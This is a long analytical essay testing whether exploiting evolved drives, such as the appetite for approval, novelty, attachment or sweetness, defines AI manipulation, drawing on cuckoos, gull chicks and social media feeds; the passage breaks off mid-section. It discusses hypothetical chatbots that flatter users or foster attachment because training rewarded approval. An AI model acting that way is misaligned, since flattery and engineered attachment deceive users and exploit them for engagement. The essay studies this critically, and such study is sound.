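# Is exploiting evolved psychological mechanisms a workable test for AI manipulation?

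## The proposed test and its rivals

Manipulation is a form of influence that philosophers usually place between coercion, which takes away a person's options or attaches penalties to them, and rational persuasion, which gives the person reasons to weigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who has failed to argue Tonya into doing what he wants. He can still flatter and charm her until she wants to please him. He can also make her feel guilty, nag her, play up her fears, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. Most people would call most of these tactics manipulative, even though Tonya still makes her own choice and often knows what Irving wants.

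Some influence that is neither argument nor force seems harmless. A candidate who wears a good suit to an interview sways the interviewer without giving much evidence about what he is like in an ordinary week, but it would be odd to call him a manipulator. An account of manipulation therefore has to say which influence of this kind is manipulative, and philosophers have not agreed on the answer.

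Conversational AI has made the line between manipulation and legitimate influence a practical matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and says that harmful manipulation is difficult to separate from legitimate influence. This description doesn't cover some of Irving's tactics, such as nagging, because people can tell when they are being nagged.

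One proposal uses evolutionary biology to distinguish manipulation from other kinds of influence. People evolved drives for social approval, novelty, attachment and much else because those drives were once useful to the people who had them. Under this proposal, an AI system manipulates someone when it triggers such a drive but provides nothing of what the drive is for. The proposal is attractive because it would replace contested notions such as autonomy with a biological fact.

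### The evolved-mechanism test

Stated that loosely, the idea fits almost anything. On a stricter version, the evolved-mechanism test, an output of an AI system (a message, a notification, a ranked feed, a tone of voice) manipulates a person when these conditions hold:

1. The output engages a psychological drive in that person.
2. Natural selection kept the drive because of some effect it had. That effect is the drive's selected function.
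3. The output gets the response that the drive normally produces, without serving the selected function.
4. In a stronger version only: developers chose the output, or training favoured it, because it gets that response.

Suppose a chatbot praises a dull poem. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that the brain's reward system responds to being liked or understood much as it responds to material rewards, so the praise plausibly engages a drive to be liked. Suppose also that natural selection kept that drive because people in good standing with their group got help and protection. The poet enjoys the praise and comes back for more, but gains no standing with anyone. This case would meet the test. It would also meet the stronger version if training favoured praise because users rated it highly.

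The test is a reconstruction. No single author appears to have stated it in this form, and the nearest published ideas each lack part of it. Kirk and colleagues use "social reward hacking" to mean an AI's use of social cues to serve its own short-term objective at the user's expense, but they measure that expense in long-term well-being and do not use selected function. Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues (2023) do use function, arguing that social media algorithms exploit people's bias towards learning from prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional information. They call the result "functional misalignment". Scientific American's *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other* explains the term by saying that social learning supports cooperation and problem-solving, while companies design the algorithms to increase engagement. This is very nearly the third condition, but Brady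 and colleagues use it to explain conflict and misinformation rather than to define manipulation.

Popular versions of the test are looser. The Center for Humane Technology's *How Social Media Hacks Our Brains* says evolved biology has vulnerabilities that persuasive technology exploits, and the blog post *Falling In Love With AI* (2026) calls AI a powerful tool for hacking evolved brain pathways. Mishra (2025), in *Irresistible by Design*, treats AI companions as supernormal stimuli, meaning exaggerated cues that draw a stronger response than the natural ones. The HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* presents a working paper by Julian De Freitas, who calls these companions "hyper attachment" targets. All of these sources identify a drive and a technology that triggers it. They are less clear about what separates exploiting a drive from merely appealing to it,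 and the function condition is an attempt to supply that distinction.

None of the accounts that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys in its entry on manipulation rests on evolved function, but several mention weakness. Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that a manipulator either deceives the target or plays on a supposed weakness. Shlomo Cohen, in his 2025 book, counts the exploitation of psychological vulnerabilities among the features that make an influence look manipulative. Neither idea settles what makes something a weakness. Fondness for one's children can lead a person to act against her interests, but few would call it a defect. Under the evolved-mechanism test, a drive is a weakness wherever someone can trigger its response without serving its function. If this criterion holds up, it is the test's main contribution.

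### Selected function and evolutionary mismatch

A selected function is the effect of a trait that explains why natural selection kept it. Noses hold up glasses, but humans do not have noses for that reason. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives this example and traces the idea to the philosopher Larry Wright's analysis from the 1970s. On Wright's analysis, "the function of X is Z" means that X is there because it does Z, and that Z is a consequence of X's being there. Later philosophers, among them Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, tied the "because" to a history of natural selection. Their version allows for malfunction, which the evolved-mechanism test requires, because an output can trigger a drive's response without serving the drive's purpose only if there is some fact about what the drive is supposed to achieve.

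Wright's formula also fits the fourth condition surprisingly well. If training reinforced a flattering reply because users approved of it, the reply is there because it wins approval. The stronger version of the test therefore compares the history that shaped the drive with the history that shaped the output, to see whether they favour different results. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) note in *Online manipulation* that theorists almost always portray manipulation as something only an agent with intentions can do. Such accounts are hard to apply to a language model. The test has an advantage here because a training history is easier to establish than an intention, at least for anyone with access to the training records.

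The drive's history is harder to establish. Feathers may have spread first because they helped in mating displays, then because they kept animals warm, and later because they made good flight surfaces, so a feather's function depends on the period one picks. *Teleological Notions in Biology* reports Ron Amundson and George Lauder's complaint that functions defined by past selection are too vague to test, and Peter Godfrey-Smith's reply that only recent selection should count. Many critics remain unconvinced. The wish for company or the pull of novelty also leaves much less evidence than feathers, which fossilize, so the function in the poetry example had to be assumed.

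When an environment changes faster than a trait can evolve, the trait may stop doing what it was selected to do. Biologists call this evolutionary mismatch. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016) defines it as a deviation in the environment that prevents a trait from producing its selected effects or makes it less able to.

The usual example is sugar. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, describe the evolved preference as a rule to eat sweet food immediately whenever it is available. Where food was scarce and sweetness meant ripe fruit, the rule secured calories before they were gone. *The Human Sweet Tooth* points out that sweetness also indicated safety, because sweet things in nature are rarely poisonous. People still have this preference in a world of soft drinks, and Yong and colleagues describe it as "hijacked"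 by companies that mass-produce unhealthy food. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* reports that only 9% of children and 19% of adults in the United Kingdom keep within the recommended intake of free sugars.

Those figures do not measure how much of the excess comes from the evolved preference, because prices, habit and advertising also contribute. *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* distinguishes an innate preference, which peaks in childhood and adolescence, from a learned one that may grow with exposure to sweet food. The food industry may therefore have partly created the craving it exploits in adults, in which case natural selection explains less than the textbook version suggests. Evolved and learned preferences will probably be harder to separate for social approval or attachment to a machine, since the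 evidence for sugar is about as good as for any case.

A mismatch need not be bad for anyone. Cofnas gives the example of a mouse with an evolved ability to escape from cats. In a place without cats, the ability never serves its function, and the mouse is better off. He proposes his neutral definition in place of an earlier one by Elisabeth Lloyd and colleagues, who restrict the word to detrimental cases. The choice matters for a test of manipulation because, on the neutral definition, identifying a mismatch does not show that anybody has wronged the user. Lloyd's definition does require harm, but then the moral judgment would rest on the harm rather than the biology.

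### Three readings of "bypass"

People who find the idea persuasive tend to say that a product "bypasses" the purpose of a drive, or bypasses the person. This can mean that the drive produces its response but not the effect it evolved to produce. It can also mean that a cue that used to indicate food or a friend is present without the food or the friend, or that the person acts before considering whether to.

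Cofnas's classification helps with two of these. He distinguishes environments that make an organism misrepresent what is in front of it from environments that it represents correctly but where its response no longer achieves its purpose. A counterfeit cue is a case of misrepresentation, but a function can fail in either kind of environment.

Sweet things show how far the three claims can separate. Artificial sweeteners, as *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis* puts it, dissociate sweetness from calories, which makes it possible to vary one element at a time:

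| Case | Function fails | Cue is counterfeit | Deliberation skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shopper reads the label and picks a diet cola | Yes | Yes | No |
| An underweight patient knowingly eats porridge with artificial sweetener | No, the porridge supplies the calories | Yes | No |
| A hungry hiker grabs a sugared drink without a thought | No | No | Yes |
| A well-fed office worker deliberately orders a fourth sugared cola | Yes, on a broad view of the function | No, the sugar is real | No |

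The verdict in the office worker's row depends on how we describe the function of a sweet tooth. If the function is to obtain calories, the fourth cola serves it, and the evolved-mechanism test finds no manipulation by the soft drink company, even though people use this case to explain mismatch. If the function is to keep the eater alive and well, the cola fails to serve it, but so does nearly anything that is bad for people, and the test begins to look like a test of harm. Biology does not obviously settle which description is right. Millikan's framework, which Cofnas uses, identifies a mechanism's function by the end result for which natural selection favoured it, such as getting honey or escaping lions. Calories seem to be that sort of result, which favours the narrow description. An advocate of the test who wants it to count the soft drink company as manipulative will have to say why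 the broader description is right.

The numbered conditions use the claim that the function fails, and they should continue to, because the other two claims overlap with existing tests. A counterfeit cue is close to plain deception, which existing accounts of manipulation already handle, and skipped deliberation is the rational-agency test restated in biological terms. Writers on AI often combine the ideas. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, defines manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in judgment and adds that it often uses them to get past deliberative scrutiny. That is a reasonable description of typical cases, but it becomes a problem when someone cites a case of skipped deliberation as support for a claim about evolved function.

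### Three rival tests

The rational-agency test counts an influence as manipulative when it bypasses or corrupts a person's ability to respond to reasons. It easily explains why subliminal advertising would be manipulation if it worked as claimed. But it is hard to settle how much bypassing counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that none of Irving's tactics qualifies on a strict reading, because Tonya goes on deliberating through all of them. On a loose reading, any non-rational influence counts, so even a graphic warning about smoking is manipulation. More careful versions ask whether the influence makes the person's deliberation worse, but their proponents then need to explain what makes deliberation worse.

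The consent test counts an influence as manipulative when the person has not validly agreed to it, or would not if they understood it. The political theorist Robert Goodin proposed part of this test in 1980, when he asked whether an interference was deceptive and also contrary to the "putative will" of the people subject to it. Kirk and colleagues suggest something similar when they call for systems that help users notice relationship patterns they "would not reflectively endorse if made aware of them". If manipulation makes consent invalid, as medical ethicists commonly hold, then it is circular to define manipulation as influence without valid consent. The consent test therefore has to define validity in other terms, such as what the person knew and how easily they could refuse. It also has to address the philosopher Sarah Buss's argument that people would not reject all manipulation, since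 courtship involves a fair amount of it and they would not want courtship without it.

The outcome test judges an influence only by harm, counting it as manipulative when it leaves the person worse off by some stated measure, such as money spent, hours lost or scores on a loneliness scale. The test appeals because researchers know how to run it, but the verdict can change with the measure they choose or how long they wait before measuring. Philosophers seldom defend it as a full account of manipulation. A person can benefit from being manipulated and still have a complaint. For this reason, showing that nudged people did well does not settle the dispute over nudges, which are small changes in how officials or firms present a choice, meant to steer people towards better options.

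### What a test has to do

According to the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, any theory must identify which influences are manipulative and explain why manipulation is wrong when it is wrong. A test that companies, auditors or courts would apply to AI systems must also meet a third standard, which is that it relies on evidence they can get.

A test sorts cases correctly if it agrees with our judgments about clear cases, such as Iago's treatment of Othello, the philosophers' favourite. Jongepier and Klenk give two reasons for modesty about this method. The intuitions that decide which cases are clear may belong mostly to philosophers from rich Western countries, and instances of manipulation may only resemble a few paradigms, without any feature common to them all. A wrong verdict on a borderline case should therefore count little against a test, but one on a clear case, such as a guilt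 trip or a diet cola, counts heavily.

Each test requires different evidence, and each kind presents its own difficulty. The evolved-mechanism test requires a defensible claim about what a drive evolved to do, and its stronger version also requires records of how a company trained its model. The rational-agency test requires some knowledge of how the user reasoned. Consent is easier to ask about, although people's answers to "would you have minded?" may depend on how the question describes the product. The outcome test requires measurements over time and a comparison group.

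The evolved-mechanism test seems weakest at explaining why manipulation is wrong. Nobody is obliged to use a drive for the function it was selected for, and the shopper with the diet cola defeats that function on purpose. A defender can reply that selected functions usually track things people care about for their own sake. Someone who wants company wants another person to be there, and has a grievance if the product supplies only the feeling. This is a good reply, but it explains the wrong by what the person wanted rather than by the biology. The selected function then serves as evidence of a wrong that some other account has to describe.

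The evolved-mechanism test can still be useful as evidence of manipulation, even if it fails as a definition. A definition must fit every clear case, so a single convincing counterexample damages it. Manipulation only has to be more likely where a warning sign appears, and the sign's value depends on how often it misleads. As a definition, the test already faces two kinds of counterexample. First, it can include cases that aren't manipulation. The diet cola meets the first three conditions, and the fourth as well if the manufacturer chose the sweetener for its taste, yet selling it with an honest label manipulates nobody. Second, the test can miss manipulation. Suppose guilt evolved because it led people to repair valuable relationships. A father who guilt-trips his daughter into visiting, and thereby mends their relationship, has manipulated her even though her guilt served its function.

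Some philosophers think practical work can proceed without a definition of manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of an influence that prompts the accusation of manipulation and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough to identify what governments should regulate. The evolved-mechanism test could be useful in either project if it can distinguish manipulative replies from others. Nearly every warm, funny or interesting chatbot reply engages some evolved drive, and a test that flagged all of them would not make that distinction.

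## Cuckoo chicks and oversized eggs

Biologists studied how one animal exploits another's evolved responses long before anyone accused chatbots of doing this to people, and much of their work was on birds. The evolved-mechanism test also has its best chance of success with birds. An experimenter can swap the chicks in a nest, play recordings beside it or hold a painted stick in front of a hatchling, and then measure how the birds respond. A warbler can't give reasons or consent, so the outcome test is the only rival that applies.

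### Painted rods and giant eggs

Newly hatched herring gulls peck at the red spot on a parent's yellow bill, and the parent regurgitates food for them. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed chicks a series of model heads to find out which features set off the pecking. He and A. C. Perdeck reported in 1950 that the most effective model they found was a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip. The rod hardly looked like a gull, and it became one of the first supernormal stimuli on record.

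In Tinbergen's original data, from 1948, chicks pecked more at a black spot than at a red one. He later blamed his procedure, because he had shown the red model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures, which then showed a preference for red. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, repeated the experiment with replicas of his models. Red came first when they showed all the models equally often, but not when they showed the red model more often, because the chicks lost interest in it. Tinbergen's correction was about right, although he never ran the experiment that would have justified it.

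The red rod has held up fairly well too. In *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, Ross-Smith (2009) tested it on a related species on Flat Holm in the Bristol Channel. In one experiment, chicks pecked the rod an average of 20.9 times in 30 seconds and a card model of an adult's head 10.4 times. Adding only the rod's white stripes to the model head raised the average to 17.1, while a longer or thinner bill made almost no difference. In another experiment, the rod drew 22.0 pecks and the ordinary head 20.1, not a significant difference. Most of the other models there had several of the rod's features, and Ross-Smith suspects that they kept the chicks pecking hard at everything. The size of a supernormal effect seems to depend a good deal on what else the animal has just seen.

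It is less clear why the rod works. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a crouching chick first sees its parent's bill from below, where the red spot looks long and thin. Ross-Smith showed 31 incubator-hatched chicks a model of the bill from that angle, and they pecked it about as often as the ordinary side view. She leans instead towards the idea that the rod looks like food, since young chicks eat reddish, segmented worms. But she could not rule out the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran's suggestion that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system is built.

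This dispute does not affect the evolved-mechanism test. Pecking may have evolved to make a parent regurgitate or to seize a worm, and the preference for stripes may have no function. On any of these views, the chick is pecking for food, and a painted knitting needle provides none.

Eggs produce similar results. Tinbergen reported in *The Study of Instinct* (1951) that oystercatchers offered a normal-sized egg, a herring gull's egg and a giant model mostly chose the giant. Gerard Baerends and Rudi Drent later made a less exaggerated model, slightly larger and more finely speckled than a herring gull's egg, which the gulls preferred to their own (Davies, 1999, *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*). A gull sitting on such a model meets the first three conditions of the test. The model engages the drive to incubate, natural selection kept that drive because it hatches chicks, and the model will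 never hatch. The fourth condition also holds, because the experimenters picked the model for its effect.

### A chick that sounds like a brood

A female common cuckoo removes one egg from another bird's nest and lays her own in its place, all in less than ten seconds. Her chick hatches first, and within hours, still naked and blind, it pushes the other eggs and any chicks out of the nest. The hosts feed it for about 20 days in the nest and for another two weeks after it leaves, even as it grows to six times their weight.

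One popular explanation was that the chick's great size and bright red mouth overwhelm its hosts. Davies and his co-workers tested this by giving reed warblers a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo chick. The warblers brought it less food than they bring a cuckoo, so size alone was not enough. When the researchers played the cuckoo's begging call from a loudspeaker by the nest, the warblers fed the blackbird or thrush as much as they would have fed a cuckoo. A recording of a whole brood of reed warblers had the same effect, but the call of a single warbler chick, played beside ordinary broods, did not increase feeding. A single warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, a whole brood about 3.6 times, and a single cuckoo chick 5.6 times.

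A cuckoo chick's begging call is exaggerated, but Davies notes that hosts feed the chick at about the rate they would feed an average brood of their own, although they can work harder for a while if their brood grows. Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999) explain why in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*. Reed warblers decide how much food to bring by combining what they see with what they hear. A cuckoo shows them one open mouth where a brood would show several, and its frantic call makes up for the missing mouths. Ross-Smith cites this work to support the claim that hosts find cuckoo chicks irresistible, but its findings are nearly the opposite.

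A cuckoo chick gets an ordinary amount of care, and its hosts lose because the care goes to the wrong chick. A companion app could waste someone's affection in the same way without being more attractive than a friend, and so without being a supernormal stimulus, which is how AI companions are popularly described. Showing that a product is unusually compelling is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the evolved-mechanism test.

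The cuckoo chick's begging call doesn't work on every bird. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) played cuckoo calls at the nests of barn swallows in north-eastern China, where swallows rarely raise cuckoos. They expected the parents to bring more food, but males brought less than they did in silence or when they heard recordings of swallow chicks. Females also brought less, though only when the recorded cuckoos had grown up with the usual local host, the Oriental reed warbler. The cuckoo recordings were slightly quieter than the swallow ones, but that can't explain why males brought less food than they did in silence. A cue that exploits one audience can put off another, so evidence that an output engages a drive has to come from the audience it is claimed to affect.

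### Signals as manipulation

Richard Dawkins and John Krebs proposed a general theory of this sort of exploitation in 1978. They argued that natural selection favours a signal when it changes another animal's behaviour to the signaller's advantage, whether or not the other animal gains, and they called this manipulation. Earlier students of animal behaviour had tended to treat signals as a way of sharing information to the benefit of both sides. In a later paper, Dawkins and Krebs added that selection also acts on the receivers, who evolve to resist signals that harm them too much and to read the signaller's intentions.

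Cuckoo eggs fit the theory well. Most European hosts throw out eggs that look unlike their own, and Davies reports that the cuckoo strains that use these hosts lay good imitations. Dunnocks accept any egg, and the cuckoos that use them lay eggs that don't match the dunnocks' plain blue ones. Cuckoos cannot use birds that nest in holes or feed their chicks on seeds, and these birds seldom reject odd eggs, which suggests that rejection evolved as a defence against cuckoos.

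According to the theory of sensory exploitation, a signal can spread because it happens to suit a bias that receivers already have. Male túngara frogs, from Central America, add a suffix to their mating call. Females of a related species prefer calls with the suffix even though their own males never produce it, so the preference is probably older than the suffix. Ross-Smith writes that such a bias could be a by-product of how the senses work, or could have evolved for another purpose, as when female fish prefer red males because red also marks nutritious food.

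Exploiting a bias in this way can be harmless. Male bowerbirds often decorate their bowers in the colours of the food they eat. A female drawn in by those colours may still end up with a better mate, because a good bower is hard to build. A test based only on triggering an existing response would treat the bowerbird and the cuckoo alike. The function condition in the evolved-mechanism test separates them, because the female's choice of mate still serves its evolved function, while the warbler's feeding of the cuckoo chick does not.

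### Counting the cost to the host

Researchers can check each condition in the cuckoo's case. Feeding rates show that the call engages the drive to feed young. That drive evolved because birds that feed their chicks leave more descendants, which nobody seriously disputes. The fourth condition requires that the call exists because it brings food. Davies leaves open whether genes fix the call or the chick learns from its hosts' reactions which calls work best, but either explanation would meet this condition.

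The host's loss, which shows that the function has failed, can be measured in eggs. Reed warblers lay four eggs on average. A pair that accepts every egg keeps all four if no cuckoo visits and loses them all if one does. A pair that tries to remove a well-disguised cuckoo egg picks the wrong egg 30% of the time. In the other 70% of cases, it saves 2.5 of its own eggs on average, because the cuckoo has taken one and the warblers crack some during the removal. It therefore saves an average of 0.7 × 2.5, or 1.75, eggs from a parasitized nest. In a nest without a cuckoo, mistakes reduce the average number of eggs it keeps from 4 to about 3.6.

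If *p* is the share of nests that cuckoos lay in, a pair that accepts every egg can expect 4(1 − *p*) offspring of its own, and a pair that rejects can expect 1.75*p* + 3.6(1 − *p*). Rejecting is better only when *p* is above roughly 19%. Across Britain *p* is about 6%, so most reed warblers do better to accept a convincing egg and occasionally lose a brood.

An animal can therefore be open to manipulation without any defect or evolutionary mismatch. The warblers' habit of accepting eggs is a good one in an environment that contains cuckoos. Some other hosts are probably just behind in the arms race. Brown-headed cowbirds, which also lay in other birds' nests, have spread across North America in the last two centuries, and their newer host species reject fewer eggs than their older ones. Davies thinks both situations occur in nature.

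However, the evolved-mechanism test succeeds with cuckoos because it depends on the same thing as the outcome test, which is surviving offspring. Natural selection kept parental feeding because it produced surviving offspring, and biologists measure the harm to the host by the offspring it loses. The two tests can therefore hardly give different results for a warbler, though they easily can for people, as with the shopper and the diet cola. The cuckoo case also can't help explain what is wrong with manipulation, since nobody blames the chick and Dawkins and Krebs used the word as a technical term.

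### The matching problem

To apply the test to people, someone has to find out what human drives evolved to do. The philosopher Subrena Smith doubts that anyone can. Smith (2019), in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?*, argues that an evolutionary explanation of a psychological mechanism has to establish three things:

1. The mechanism that people have today corresponds to one that their ancestors had.
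2. It descends from that ancestral mechanism.
3. It has kept the function for which natural selection favoured the ancestral one.

She calls the difficulty of showing all this the matching problem, and concludes that evolutionary psychology, as its practitioners currently understand it, is impossible.

To show that the pleasure people get from praise is an evolved psychological mechanism, we would first need evidence that people in the Pleistocene responded to approval in much the way we do. We would then need to show that we inherited the response genetically, because similar upbringing can produce similar minds in every generation without selection. Finally, we would need to show that selection favoured the response for a particular effect, such as winning help from the group, and that it still has that function.

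Smith's example shows why resemblance and universality aren't enough to identify an adaptation. Readers have a patch of cortex that specializes in written words. Writing is less than six thousand years old, too recent for natural selection to have built a brain region for it, so the patch must develop as people learn to read. A scientist who knew nothing about the history of writing could easily mistake the patch for an adaptation.

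*The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry* (Maung, 2024) uses the vertebrate heart to show what a successful evolutionary explanation looks like. Fossils show that ancient vertebrates had similar hearts. Comparisons between living species indicate that these hearts share a line of descent. Models of pumping efficiency show why selection would have favoured them. Maung argues that all three methods fail for most psychological traits. Thoughts leave no fossils, our last common ancestor with chimpanzees lived about six million years ago, and we know too little about prehistoric life to model which feelings selection would have favoured.

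Defenders of evolutionary psychology can reply that this demands too much, since biologists are confident about the function of a warbler's urge to feed its chicks even though no fossil records it. That is a fair objection to requiring fossils, but biologists who study cuckoos have good substitutes. They can compare dozens of potential host species, including some that cuckoos never use, and count surviving young in environments like those where the behaviour presumably evolved. Both methods are harder to apply to humans, who are the only surviving species of their genus and mostly live in environments very different from those of their ancestors.

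A second defence is that we know more than Smith allows. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, point out that our ancestors nursed their young, hunted, gathered, chose mates and used tools. Other animals share some of the mechanisms involved in human emotion, such as the stress response. Maung accepts these facts but finds them too general. Many kinds of mind could have managed a life of hunting and nursing, and an evolutionary explanation of inflammation, which is common in depression, would not explain depression. Maung's reply is more convincing for depression than for simpler drives. A taste for sugar and an infant's distress at separation have recognizable counterparts in other mammals, while shame or concern for one's reputation may not.

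Evolutionary psychologists also say that their hypotheses make testable predictions about people alive today. The gull experiments suggest that they are partly right. Tinbergen and Perdeck's idea about the view from below was an evolutionary hypothesis, and Ross-Smith derived a prediction from it that failed when tested, without any need for fossil evidence. But her results didn't rule out two other explanations, one of which denied that the preference was an adaptation. Predictions of this kind seem more useful for eliminating explanations than for choosing between those that remain, and Maung thinks that evidence about present-day minds usually isn't enough to choose between them.

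"Impossible" is probably too strong, at least for the simpler drives. An auditor wouldn't need certainty either and could work with a function that was only likely. But the test needs a specific function. Maung grants that evolution has shaped human minds in ways that leave people open to certain kinds of distress, but that claim is too broad to help decide whether a particular message serves a particular drive.

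### One drive, several functions

In psychiatry, evolutionary explanations of depression differ widely. Jerome Wakefield thinks depression is a breakdown of mechanisms that evolved to regulate sadness and loss. Others think depression is itself an adaptation. John Price and colleagues proposed that it kept our ancestors out of fights with dominant members of small groups. Randolph Nesse proposed that it stopped them from abandoning one project too quickly for another. Steven Hollon and colleagues think it keeps people's attention on a difficult problem until they solve it, and may still be useful today. Depression could also be a by-product of something else, or a product of modern life.

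Maung cites family and twin studies that put the heritability of major depression at 37%, and molecular studies that put it at 8.9%. Even the higher figure would show only that genetic differences go along with differences in who becomes depressed, not why selection kept the genes, which may have had quite different effects in our ancestors.

Suppose a chatbot soothes a depressed man so well that he stops thinking about his failing marriage. If Hollon is right, the chatbot has defeated the purpose of his low mood. If Price is right, it may have served that purpose, provided the soothing also keeps him out of a fight he would lose. If Wakefield is right, his depression never served its function.

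The same thing happens with approval. The earlier verdict on the flattered poet rested on one assumed function, and others are plausible too. The table sets her case beside that of a chatbot that accurately praises a good poem:

| Supposed function of the drive | Accurate praise for a good poem | Flattery for a dull poem |
|---|---|---|
| To win help and protection from the group | Manipulative, because a chatbot's approval brings no allies | Manipulative |
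| To learn how one's work measures up | Not manipulative | Manipulative |
| To keep people practising skills that take years to master | Not manipulative | Not manipulative, if she keeps writing |

Most people would pick the middle row because it condemns flattery and permits honest praise. Preferring those verdicts isn't evidence that the mechanism evolved for that function. Someone who chooses the function this way has already decided what counts as manipulation, so the biology plays no part in the decision. A company could choose the bottom row in the same way, because it prefers that row's verdicts.

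### Evidence for a human case

To make a convincing case about humans, researchers would have to show that the output engages the drive in question. The blackbird experiment is a good model for this, because the researchers used a loudspeaker beside the chick to add one cue, left the rest of the nest alone and measured the change. Experiments on chatbots can do something similar by varying how strongly a model's replies encourage a relationship with the user and looking for a dose-response curve.

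Establishing the drive's function would take several kinds of evidence. It would help to find the drive in a recognizable form in related species, and to find it in human societies that raise children in very different ways. Researchers would also need to test whether people acquire the drive by learning, as they do the reading region. Data on whether it still improves survival or reproduction would help but wouldn't settle the question, since a trait can be useful now for reasons unrelated to its origin.

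Auditors might not need to settle on a single function. With the gull chicks, every serious candidate led to the same verdict on the painted rod. An auditor could require the same agreement in a human case, and treat the test as inconclusive wherever plausible functions lead to different verdicts. Under that rule, the test could not decide the case of the praised poet. The rule would also prevent anyone from choosing a function to get the verdict they want.

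Finally, researchers have to measure whether the mechanism failed to serve its function. They can count a warbler's chicks, but for a person they would need to check whether the supposed benefit arrived, for example whether a user who felt supported had anyone to turn to when she fell ill. Attachment is a promising candidate for this kind of study because infants of many species depend on a caregiver and protest at separation. The appetite for novelty looks harder to study, since almost anything new might have been worth investigating for a foraging animal.

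## Endless feeds and the like button

Critics accuse social media companies of exploiting two evolved drives, the appetite for novelty and the wish for approval. They made this charge years before anyone made it against chatbots. It is easier to examine because researchers have run large experiments on social media use and critics have sued the companies.

### How a feed keeps people scrolling

A recommender feed is a stream of posts or videos that software chooses for each user. For each item it could show, the software estimates how likely the user is to click, watch to the end, like or share. It combines these estimates into a score, shows the highest-scoring items first, and uses the user's reactions to improve its next estimates. Sunstein's *Manipulation* lists cases to test what counts as manipulative, starting with such a feed. In his example, a platform that aims to maximize engagement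 uses AI to learn whether someone prefers videos about tennis or the latest conspiracy theory, and some users seem to become addicted.

Engineers can build a ranked feed without a theory of human nature. If videos of quarrels keep people watching, the ranking will favour them, even if no engineer thought about quarrels. The fourth condition of the evolved-mechanism test is that developers chose the output, or training favoured it, because of the response it gets. This is therefore easy to establish for a ranked feed.

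Other features add to the effect of the ranking. Most videos are forgettable, but any swipe might bring a very good one. Pigeons and rats respond persistently when food arrives after an unpredictable number of pecks or presses, which is why people compare feeds to slot machines. The like button turns other people's approval into a number that everyone can see. Infinite scroll loads new items before the user reaches the bottom of the page, and autoplay starts the next video, so a feed, unlike a newspaper, has no last page.

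### Two drives and their histories

The usual evolutionary explanation for curiosity is that animals that investigated new places and objects found more food and learned where the dangers were. This has fairly good support, since many species explore without a food reward and laboratory monkeys will work for a look through a window. Smith's matching problem is therefore less serious for curiosity than for most other drives. But the proposed function is vague. If curiosity evolved to gather information that might be useful one day, a feed supplies plenty of it, and it is hard to exclude even a video about restoring a rusty knife.

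People who argue that humans evolved to want approval because good standing brought help and protection often cite brain imaging studies in which responses to likes overlap with responses to food or money. But money is far too recent for humans to have evolved a drive to collect it, so the overlap shows that likes work as rewards without showing where their value comes from.

Unlike a chatbot's praise, a like also usually comes from a person. If a friend likes a photograph of someone's new baby, the approval is real and may help to maintain the friendship, which is roughly what the drive for approval is supposed to do. This defence of the like button is weaker when the likes come from strangers. Dittmer (2026) writes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that TikTok led social media away from people's real-world connections.

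### Do people post for likes?

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, treated posting like lever-pressing in a Skinner box, the cage in which psychologists study how rewards shape an animal's behaviour. Posting again soon takes effort, but waiting means going without likes. Let *t* be the time between posts, *c* a measure of how much effort quick posting takes, and *r* the average rate at which likes arrive. In the simplest version of the theory, the combined burden of effort and missed likes is *c*/*t* + *rt*, which is lowest when *t* = √(*c*/*r*). Someone whose likes arrive four times as fast should therefore wait half as long before posting again.

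The researchers fitted a model of this kind to more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest used forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening. Past likes helped predict how long a user would wait before the next post, even after the analysis accounted for the user's earlier waits. For about 70% of the Instagram users, the learning model did better than one in which people post at a steady pace regardless of the response. In an experiment with 176 people on a mock platform, changing the rate of likes changed how quickly people posted, as the model predicted.

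This is good evidence that likes affect posting, but the study didn't measure scrolling. Its model also uses the average rate of likes, so its success is no evidence for the slot machine comparison, which depends on unpredictable rewards.

The results don't show that anyone is exploiting an evolved drive for approval either. The theory came from research on animals and applies to rewards of any kind. It would also describe a busker who plays more often in streets where passers-by are generous. The ability to learn from rewards did evolve, and its function is presumably to make animals repeat actions that were rewarded. Someone who posts more when likes are plentiful is doing that, so the mechanism is working as it should. To show that it is failing, an advocate of the evolved-mechanism test would have to show that likes are worthless to the person who gets them, which Lindström and colleagues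 did not study.

### Paying for a limit

Economists have studied the problem without evolutionary claims, by asking whether people use social media more than they want to. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, describe an experiment they ran in 2020 with 1,933 American adults recruited through Facebook advertisements. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

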